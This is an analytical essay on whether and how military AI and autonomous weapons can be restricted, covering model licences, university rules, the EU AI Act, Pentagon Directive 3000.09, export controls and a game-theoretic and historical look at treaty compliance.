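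In June 2024, Chinese researchers, including scientists from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had adapted it from an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use. When the work drew public attention that November, Meta said the army's use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. It could in principle have sued, but a case against the Chinese army in a Chinese court would have had little chance.

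ChatBIT was probably not very dangerous. Its developers tested it on question answering, the base model was already old, and 100,000 dialogues is a small amount of training data. The paper shows that the licence did not prevent military research, but not that the Chinese army fielded the system or fought or planned better as a result.

Within days of the reports, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, and Scale AI, a data company, released a version called Defense Llama. The ban on military use had deterred American contractors, who can be sued, but it had never kept Llama out of Chinese military laboratories. A licence of this kind restrains people who obey contracts, and a government at odds with the supplier's country is the least likely to obey one.

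The Chinese company DeepSeek also released early models under a licence that banned all military use, then moved to a standard open licence with no such ban. By 2025 the Chinese military was requesting systems built on DeepSeek's models in its purchasing documents. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the military as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. A limit that depends on suppliers' refusal will therefore restrict some states more than their rivals, which gives each government a reason to override its own companies.

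A licence would matter even less for the drone. The contractor needs only a modest vision model, and dozens are free to download. If the software company forbade military use, the contractor could switch to another model the same afternoon.

### What can universities refuse?

Universities produce few of the leading models, but they train the people who build them and publish many of the methods. Some universities have rules against military research.

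About 70 German universities have adopted a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen passed one of the first in 1986. A clause can stop a professor from accepting a contract from an arms manufacturer, but it can't do much about dual-use research, since a paper on recognising vehicles in aerial photographs looks the same whether a traffic planner or an army uses it. Many clauses also let an ethics committee or the researchers themselves decide what counts as civilian.

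These rules are also losing political support. In 2024 Bavaria banned civil clauses at its public universities and gave the German armed forces a stronger claim to cooperation. The clauses have changed which institutions take military money, but there is no good evidence that they have kept any technology from the German army. Companies and research institutes without a clause can do the same work.

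In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea that had opened a joint research centre on military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that assurance almost at once and said that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. The organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, called off the boycott within days.

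The researchers got what they asked for. Their threat was credible because a university, unlike an arms company, depends on its international standing. But if Shin was telling the truth about KAIST's intentions, the boycott did not end any weapons project. The research centre stayed open, nobody gained the right to inspect it, and Hanwha remained free to do the work itself.

A similar boycott would have little influence on China's defence universities, because a promise to avoid military work would contradict their purpose. Seven of them, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence, come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and do a lot of weapons research. Another, the National University of Defense Technology, belongs to the armed forces.

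Foreign universities can refuse to work with Chinese military researchers. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2018 that the Chinese army had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad to study and work since 2007, and reported that some had concealed their military ties. Turning them away might slow the transfer of skills that can't be learned from published papers. But universities would also exclude civilian researchers they mistook for military ones, and the effect on Chinese weapons is unknown.

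Software suppliers have also cut off some of these universities. In 2020 MathWorks, the American company that makes the engineering program MATLAB, stopped serving the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University after Washington restricted exports to them. Students complained publicly, because engineers use MATLAB for work ranging from coursework to control systems. MathWorks was acting in line with its government, and it could refuse to renew the universities' licences. Even so, the public evidence shows disrupted coursework, but not that either university delivered a weapon late.

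## Do national laws carry out international limits on military AI?

The American export restrictions that led MathWorks to cut off two Chinese universities also bound its American competitors. The main advantage of a law over a company's own policy is that a customer turned away by one supplier can't simply go to the next. But a government rarely wants to stop its own suppliers from building weapons it would like for its army. A treaty can oblige it to pass restrictions it would not have chosen on its own.

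### How a treaty reaches a private laboratory

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass national laws, and Britain did so with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Anyone who develops, produces, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life, and the Act applies to British citizens abroad. It repeats the convention's purpose test and requires companies to have a licence to work with the most dangerous chemicals. Officials can also demand the figures that Britain has to declare to the inspectorate.

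Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty similarly requires members to prevent and punish banned acts by people, or on territory, under their control. Many have passed no special law because they consider their existing criminal law sufficient. Britain's Landmines Act 1998 allows sentences of up to 14 years, but it protects British soldiers who join an operation abroad with an ally that uses mines, as long as they don't lay any themselves. A law on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, since allied armies share data and targeting software, and a broad exemption could cover much of what they do together.

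Broad criminal laws can also reach people they were not meant for. Prosecutors used the US chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and letterbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. Legislators who ban software by its purpose would need to take care not to criminalize hobbyists and researchers whose drones follow people for harmless reasons.

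If a treaty banned autonomous weapons and a country passed a law of this kind, the contractor in the drone example would commit a crime by connecting the image-recognition model to the weapon release, and its engineers would risk prison for helping. The software company would probably not be prosecuted unless it knew what the contractor planned. The government could also act earlier by requiring a licence for work on targeting software, refusing to buy weapons that lack certain safeguards, or controlling exports. All of these measures depend on officials being willing to apply them to people building weapons for their own army.

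For now, governments have no treaty limiting military AI to carry out. If the Geneva experts produce a non-binding instrument, governments will have no duty to legislate, though they still could. Their existing AI rules give some idea of how far they might go.

### What European AI law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the broadest AI laws in the world, but Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies as well as ministries. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its own AI convention for signature the same year. Article 3 of that convention excludes defence even more bluntly: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

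The AI Act's preamble bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. It also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. But governments haven't finished writing the international rules, and the Geneva draft in turn relies on national procedures.

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a civilian model depends on who adapts it and for whom. If a software company sells an image-recognition model to roof inspectors in France, the Act covers the product but imposes few duties on such a harmless use. If a contractor retrains the model and supplies it only to an army, the Act doesn't cover the new version but still covers the civilian one. A company that sells a single product for both civilian and military use has to comply with the Act. If an army lends its drone to the police for crowd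 surveillance, the Act applies to that use.

A frontier model that an army uses for planning gets slightly more scrutiny under the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of very large models, with a threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, to also assess the most serious risks. A developer that sells the same model to banks and armies must do this work because it sells to banks, and the army may benefit from it. But the Act doesn't regulate what officers ask the model to do, and a developer that built a model only for armies would have none of these duties.

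### What does the Pentagon's directive require?

The United States has no law that bans autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense has had a policy on them since 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures.

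*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence bill, describes two rounds of approval for new autonomous weapons. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the armed forces use it in operations, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

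The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases against sudden attacks. A drone that only strikes targets its pilot has selected counts as semi-autonomous and is also exempt. With the contractor's switch, the drone would lose that exemption and have to go through both rounds of review, after which the officials could approve it.

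Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition of the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" don't have to include manual control. A human could study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate alone. For example, an officer who sent a drone to search an empty valley for trucks might satisfy the directive without seeing any of the trucks.

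This kind of review can still stop a badly designed weapon, and its reviewers have access that no foreign inspector is likely to get. But the department that wants the weapon also judges it, and can waive the procedure or rewrite the rules.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. No new edition appears to have become public by early December. Members of Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

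NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports concern among congressional Democrats that the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human involvement. The memorandum contains some evidence for and against this concern. It states that AI systems must be reliable and controllable, but also that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

The revision could broaden the directive as well as loosen it. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out that the Pentagon's definition depends on whether a system can select and engage targets, but that people still tend to apply it to drones and missiles. The two want the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to those weapons. The army's planning model might then need a senior review before it could direct strikes without an operator.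 But Bondar and Mande aim to help the United States build such software faster, so a wider definition would not necessarily make the policy stricter.

In October 2026 a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that the projects examined included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The finding shows that even a department with many lawyers and auditors can follow its written policies unevenly. It doesn't show that anyone skipped a weapons review, because the guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09.

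The Pentagon has also cut the staff who test weapons independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered. Reviewers who approve an autonomous weapon depend on its test results, so fewer testers can weaken the procedure even if the directive stays the same.

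### Would Congress write the directive into law?

On 10 June 2026 a Senate committee finished a draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the review process into law. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or stop an attack, a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

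Parts of the Senate draft went further than the Geneva text. Brazil complained in September that the experts had dropped traceability from their report, and the Senate draft would have required something very close to it. Traceability records could help American investigators work out whether a human chose a target, but foreign governments would have no right to see them.

The draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text that Senator Coons's office (2026) published would require the defense secretary to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons. Applied strictly, that would rule out drones that continue alone after losing their radio link, and this ability is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Pentagon lawyers would probably look for a looser reading,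 such as one that personnel could satisfy by checking the weapon before and after each flight.

The draft is not a ban, however. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It absolutely prohibits only the use of AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have forbidden. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft doesn't mention the directive's waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the reviews.

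The House draft was much less detailed. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and called for procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, but Congress still had to pass it. Basumallik and colleagues had warned that any final provision on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both drafts. The negotiated bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also promotes the technology, with sections on autonomy for uncrewed ships and on formations built around drones.

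Earlier defence acts have mostly made the Pentagon report what it does. The 2025 act requires it to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires it to report each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reasons and the expected duration. These reports are a form of verification in which a legislature checks its own military. Congress can respond by holding hearings or cutting funds. Other countries would learn only what Congress or the Pentagon chose to publish.

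### What can outsiders learn about China's rules?

China regulates civilian AI in detail, but its 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in China. An army laboratory that builds a model purely for its own use therefore falls outside them without a special exemption. China's cybersecurity and data security laws, by contrast, explicitly assign the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

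The commission has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. China has told other governments its views in general terms. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for weapons to remain under human control, and in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it acknowledged that national weapons reviews have some value. Neither paper specifies who in the Chinese army approves an autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass, or whether anyone has ever rejected one.

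Detailed internal rules may well exist, because the Communist Party insists on firm control of the army and has reason to distrust weapons that act without orders. But foreign governments can't rely on rules they can't read, and they can't tell whether a restrained policy reflects a legal limit or just technical caution.

Since September 2024, China has banned exporters from selling any civilian drone abroad if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use it for military purposes. Chinese components have still continued to appear in drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The ban covers only exports, so it leaves China's own army free to use the same products.

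### Who reviews new weapons?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions comes closest to a worldwide legal duty. It requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol dates from 1977 and has more than 170 parties, including Russia and China but not the United States, Israel or India. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

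Each government reviews its own weapons. Military lawyers conduct the reviews in the United States and Britain, while Sweden has a delegation that also includes medical and technical experts. Only a minority of the parties are known to conduct reviews systematically. Governments don't have to publish the results, and no international body checks them.

If the converted drone did get a second review, the lawyers would need to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, in what weather, and what it does when its confidence in a classification is low. The contractor may have designed the tests that produce those answers, and another software update a month later could make the answers obsolete.

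The legal standard is also uncertain. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan consider human control an implicit requirement of humanitarian law, while the United States treats human control and judgment as useful guidance. Two honest reviewers could agree on how a drone works and still disagree about whether it is lawful. An explicit treaty rule would help reviewers more than inspectors, because it would give every reviewer the same standard to apply.

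The planning model might not be reviewed at all. Article 36 covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is any of these. An army that classes the model as office software has no obvious duty to review it.

### Do export controls reach algorithms, data and models?

Export controls already require companies to ask how their products will be used, so they could be a model for rules on military AI. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined whether these controls cover AI, which depends on terms written for older goods. The main international standards for export controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use items. Each member applies the lists through its own laws.

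Those lists can cover AI as software or as technology. Software needs a licence if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, such as a military drone. Technology, meaning information that helps to develop, produce or use a product, needs one if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. Published material and basic research are generally exempt. Applied to the drone example, the tests give roughly these results:

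| What crosses the border | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A general learning algorithm | Usually not, because it has too many other uses |
| An open-weight vision model | Usually not, because anyone can download it |
| Labelled pictures of tanks, made for the contractor | Perhaps, if the weapon's performance depends on them |
| The vision model after retraining for the drone | Probably, as software modified for a weapon |
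| An ordinary commercial model used for planning | Usually not, unless a rule on the buyer or the end use applies |

The controls cover the contractor's work but not most of what went into it. In its analysis, SIPRI finds it somewhat encouraging that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a private data set. The choice of pictures and labels then shows what the finished model is meant to do. But a foreign contractor that starts with a downloaded model and photographs tanks in its own country never has to import anything controlled.

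Governments can also use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items because of the buyer or the intended use. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. A company that sends a planning model to the army of a country not under embargo may not need a licence. SIPRI suggests that governments name the uses of AI that should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers.

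Enforcement would still be difficult, because an engineer can email a model abroad, leaving customs officers no physical shipment to inspect. Authorities have to audit companies and search their computers for traces of such transfers. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporting anything. And if officials widened the export control lists to cover every model that an army might adapt, they would disrupt much ordinary trade and research.

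The United States briefly went further than the international lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would burden companies and damage relations with friendly countries. The rule would not have covered the drone's vision model anyway, because training that model took only about a millionth as many operations as the threshold.

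### What can an army demand as a customer?

SIPRI lists responsible procurement, alongside export controls, among the tools that could help prevent misuse. An army can ask a contractor for test results, logs and a description of the training data, which export officials and inspectors could not easily obtain. It can also withhold payment, which is a quicker penalty than prosecution. Procurement rules apply to a private laboratory without a treaty, provided that the laboratory wants the contract.

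The European Defence Fund pays for joint weapons research in the EU. Its 2021 regulation bars it from funding "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people. This rule comes closer to what campaigners want than anything the Geneva experts have adopted. However, it doesn't cover attacks on objects, and it makes an exception for defensive countermeasures. It also restricts only the fund's money, so a member state can still pay for such weapons from its national budget.

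The 2026 US defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" systems are those with at least 500 users a year, excluding any still in research or testing. A targeting model used by 40 specialists might therefore be exempt, although its mistakes could do far more harm than those of a popular tool for writing emails.

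NSPM-11 uses procurement to remove limits set by suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable a system they depend on or prevent its use. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon had already demanded the right to use suppliers' systems for any lawful purpose, and the memorandum backs that demand by threatening the whole business relationship. The government could have used the same purchasing power to require human control, but the memorandum leaves that question to the revised directive.

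### Do national rules spread or give way?

Several weapons bans began as national laws. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and Belgium became the first country to ban them in 1995, two years before the Mine Ban Treaty. Belgium banned cluster munitions in 2006, and the Oslo Process to negotiate an international ban began the following year. A country that has changed its law can show others that its army still functions without the weapon, and it has a reason to want the rule to apply to everyone.

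The Pentagon's directive has similarly influenced language. Its definition of an autonomous weapon resembles those that governments and campaigners now use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions became part of the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. However, a loose standard can spread as easily as a strict one. The Pentagon's phrase about human judgment is vague, so governments that borrow it also adopt a vague standard.

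Strict export rules can send buyers to other suppliers. For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to several countries in the Middle East, and Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese ones instead. Washington loosened its export policy in 2020, partly to win back sales. These purchases don't show that weapons laboratories would move abroad to avoid a ban, since engineers with security clearances and government contracts can't relocate as easily as a buyer can change suppliers.

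A government can also drop its own rule. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that forbade agencies to remove human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework and its associated guidance. Other American policies may still require human control, and nothing suggests that the Trump administration wants a computer to launch missiles. But a president can withdraw a memorandum quickly, whereas a prohibition like the one in the Senate draft would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

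The case for dropping limits usually rests on what rivals are doing. NSPM-11 says that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Bondar and Mande argue more specifically that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine and that the United States can't match that learning by deliberating. They recommend experiments on American training grounds, and a strict rule on use in war could still allow those.

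Institutions can make a policy harder to reverse. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027, more than a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish their work. By the time they finish, the command will have a four-star commander, career paths for robotics specialists and its own reasons to oppose a ban.

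## Why would a state comply if its rival might cheat?

American officials defend looser rules on military AI by arguing that their rivals accept hardly any. Officials in Moscow and Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. Two governments could both prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them because each expects the other to.

Game theorists study this problem with a repeated game. In every period, each of two states either keeps a ban or breaks it. A state gets *R* in a period when both keep the ban, *P* when both break it, and *T* when it cheats unnoticed. Cheating is tempting because *T* is larger than *R*, and the ban is worth having because *R* is larger than *P*. A state cares less about the future than the present, so it multiplies the next period's payoff by a weight *d*, the one after that by *d*², and so on. A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods,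 until the other state finds out and permanently breaks the ban too.

Over time, a state that keeps the ban collects *R*/(1 − *d*). A cheat collects (*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* × *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the ban is at least as good if

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, restraint holds with a detection delay of six periods but not seven. The payoffs are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how each affects the result.

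| Change | New value | Longest delay restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 periods |
| Cheating gives a bigger advantage | *T* = 9 | 2 |
| Leaders care less about the future | *d* = 0.7 | 1 |
| A world where both sides have the weapon looks tolerable | *P* = 2.5 | 2 |
| Defences blunt the cheat's advantage | *T* = 4 | 10 |
| Others punish the cheat once they find out | *P* = 0 for the cheat | 8 |

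Software makes the condition harder to meet in two ways. An army that can convert its whole drone fleet overnight gets a large advantage at once, which raises *T*. Detection may take a long time. The reported Ukrainian trial near Chasiv Yar stayed out of public view for about two years. If a period is three months, that is eight periods, which is too long to meet the condition in the basic example. If the cheating state wins a war before anyone notices, it is never punished.

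Quick conversion also helps the state that complied, which can modify its own drones within days of discovering that its rival cheated. That should discourage a government from cheating to gain a lasting lead in peacetime, but it does little to deter one planning a surprise attack.

### What the game leaves out

The formula doesn't include what a state loses if it complies and its rival cheats. A small country beside a large one may care about that loss more than anything else, and may refuse to sign even if the rival would probably keep its word.

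It also assumes no false alarms. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and a single mistake ends the deal, the deal's chance of surviving 20 periods is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Lamberth and Scharre describe a similar breakdown in 1940. Britain and Germany had at first avoided bombing each other's cities, but that August German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Governments can avoid such spirals by overlooking a first offence, but then each side knows it can cheat once without being punished.

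Real states also face more than one rival. The United States might be willing to give up a weapon if China did, but still want it against Russia. People within a state have different interests too, and the state's preferences can change over time. A president who expects to leave office in two years may care little about retaliation in year three, and the commanders and companies who would benefit from the weapon will argue for it. Voters who dislike seeing their government break a treaty push it to comply.

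### What happened in 48 wars?

Political scientists use the word reciprocity when one side keeps a limit because the other does, and only for as long as the other does. James Morrow of the University of Michigan looked for reciprocity in the wars between states from 1900 to 1991 (48 by Lamberth and Scharre's count). In *Compliance with the Laws of War*, Morrow and Jo (2006) describe splitting each war into pairs of enemies and judging how each side treated the other on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. They worked mainly from historians' accounts and scored, among other things, how serious and how frequent violations were.

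*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of a later book, reports that states complied fully in 41 per cent of the 947 cases with usable evidence. Violations were minor, or major but infrequent, in another 32 per cent. Major violations were common in 21 per cent, and the state more or less ignored the rule in the remaining 6 per cent.

Enemies tended to behave alike. On a four-level scale of compliance, the two sides were no more than one level apart in over 90 per cent of comparisons. Once one side had broken a rule, there was a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days, and a 95 per cent chance within a month. Morrow cautions that these figures don't prove the second side was retaliating, because in some wars both armies may have planned to break the rule from the start.

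In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified the latest treaty on an issue, after allowing for differences in the quality of treaties and the difficulty of policing each issue. Without those adjustments, ratification made little difference. States complied fully in 42 per cent of cases where both sides had ratified, against 39 per cent elsewhere. Democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply, but ratification on its own did not change the conduct of non-democracies. If Morrow is right, a Russian or Chinese signature on an autonomous weapons treaty would be reassuring mainly because other members could respond to a breach.

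Compliance depended about as much on what a rule covered as on reciprocity. States complied best with rules on chemical weapons and worst with rules on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals break a rule on their own, the enemy can't easily tell whether their government ordered it, and both sides can end up retaliating without having planned to.

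An autonomous drone could fall on either side of this divide. If the army keeps the banned software locked away, the drone resembles gas, because the crew can't break the rule without help from its superiors. If every drone has a switch that turns the software on, it resembles the rifle. A frightened crew that loses its radio link could flip the switch against orders, and the enemy would see the attack without knowing that the crew had disobeyed. So armies would probably find it easier to keep a rule against installing the software than a rule against turning it on, though inspectors would struggle to check either.

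Violations also tended to come early. A state had about a 15 per cent chance of breaking a given rule within the first month of a war, and the daily risk fell sharply after that. Among states that committed serious violations unusually early, Morrow found at least eleven cases where breaking the rule helped the violator even if the victim replied in kind. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Reciprocity protects countries that can hit back with the same weapon, and a country with few drones would get little protection from it. Morrow also did not find that states regularly answered a breach of one rule by breaking another, though the evidence on this is weak.

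The record behind these findings has many gaps because armies hide atrocities. Each case is a single judgment about a whole war, so researchers can't use the data to trace successive acts of revenge. A brutal war may also worsen both sides' conduct without either copying the other. Morrow used statistical methods to reduce that problem, but they can't remove it. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the finished book, Chilton finds some of the tests hard to follow and doubts that the results will apply to future conflicts, since wars between states have become rarer. Almost every country has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so past ratification is weak evidence of what a government would do today.

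Chilton's main example is the Second World War, when about 4 per cent of the western soldiers in German prison camps died, compared with 57 per cent of the Soviet ones. Germany and the western Allies had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi leaders planned the eastern war as a racial war of annihilation, however, so the lack of ratification can explain only part of the gap. Reciprocity seems to matter a lot in war, but some governments will still ignore it.

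### Russia's neighbours go back to landmines

Members of the landmine treaty promise never to use anti-personnel mines, whatever the enemy does. Russia never joined, but its neighbours Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept the ban for more than a decade before all five left within two months of one another.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
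| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states gave their reasons for leaving the landmine treaty. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) says that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* reports that Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Russia the greatest long-term threat to Europe's existence and said Lithuania needed every available means to defend itself and its allies.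 Finnish officials also cited growing threats, and Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that the Finnish army planned to start training conscripts to use mines in 2026.

Lithuania, the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, had made a similar case for withdrawing. Its government argued that the weapons would help stop a large attacking force, that Russia was using them in Ukraine, and that a country preparing to defend itself shouldn't announce which weapons it would refuse to use.

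These were serious moves. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that in October 2026 Finland was moving to restart production and planned to make a million mines. Lithuania and Poland also have production plans.

Russia already had mines when five of its neighbours gave theirs up. Those governments accepted one-sided restraint while war seemed remote, but decided it was too risky once war seemed more likely and Russia's use of mines to hold ground in Ukraine had made them look more useful. The Ukrainian foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

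The treaty's withdrawal clause probably encouraged them to leave early. A member must give six months' notice, and a member at war can't leave until the fighting is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when it mattered most, but the clause also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before one begins.

Ukraine couldn't leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this that December, and Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, points out that the treaty has no provision for suspension. Their rejection had no obvious effect on the war. UN News (2025) reports that Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, had found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

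The damage to the mine ban treaty is limited, since it still has 162 members and the five states that left did so openly and lawfully. Most of the remaining members don't border Russia, though, so their commitment has faced a much easier test. The comparison is also worrying for a ban on autonomous weapons, because drones are more useful than mines to nearly any army.

### How reliance raises the price

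In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Blanchard explains why armies want these weapons. A drone that can finish an attack alone keeps working when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. It can go where commanders won't send people, and it eases a shortage of soldiers. If it's cheap enough, the army can also afford to lose it. All of these reasons apply to Ukraine.

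Commanders in a long war would be reluctant to give up autonomous navigation, which steers a drone without a constant radio link. Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that it had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the number of drones an army needs for ten hits from about 67 to about 13.

But armies can get much of the gain without a banned weapon. If a pilot picks a truck and software steers the drone into it, a person has still chosen the target. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't cut. A ban would still rule out some uses, such as searching for targets behind enemy lines with no link at all, or sending more drones than they have pilots. However, an army with a large stock of self-steering drones already owns most of what it needs to build the banned kind.

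Accepting a ban can also become harder in peacetime, as the Pentagon builds up its Autonomous Warfare Command. A ban agreed today would mostly take away some of the United States' options. One agreed in 2032 might require it to retrain thousands of specialists, replace weapons and rewrite war plans that depend on them. Lamberth and Scharre observe that banning a weapon can be easier before armies have built it into their forces, and Wan and colleagues think military AI is approaching such a moment. Experience in Ukraine suggests that the moment is already passing for small drones.

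A single command might have the advantage of fewer accidental breaches. In Morrow's terms, American autonomous weapons would be more like gas and less like rifles, because they would all answer to the same commander, with the same training and records.

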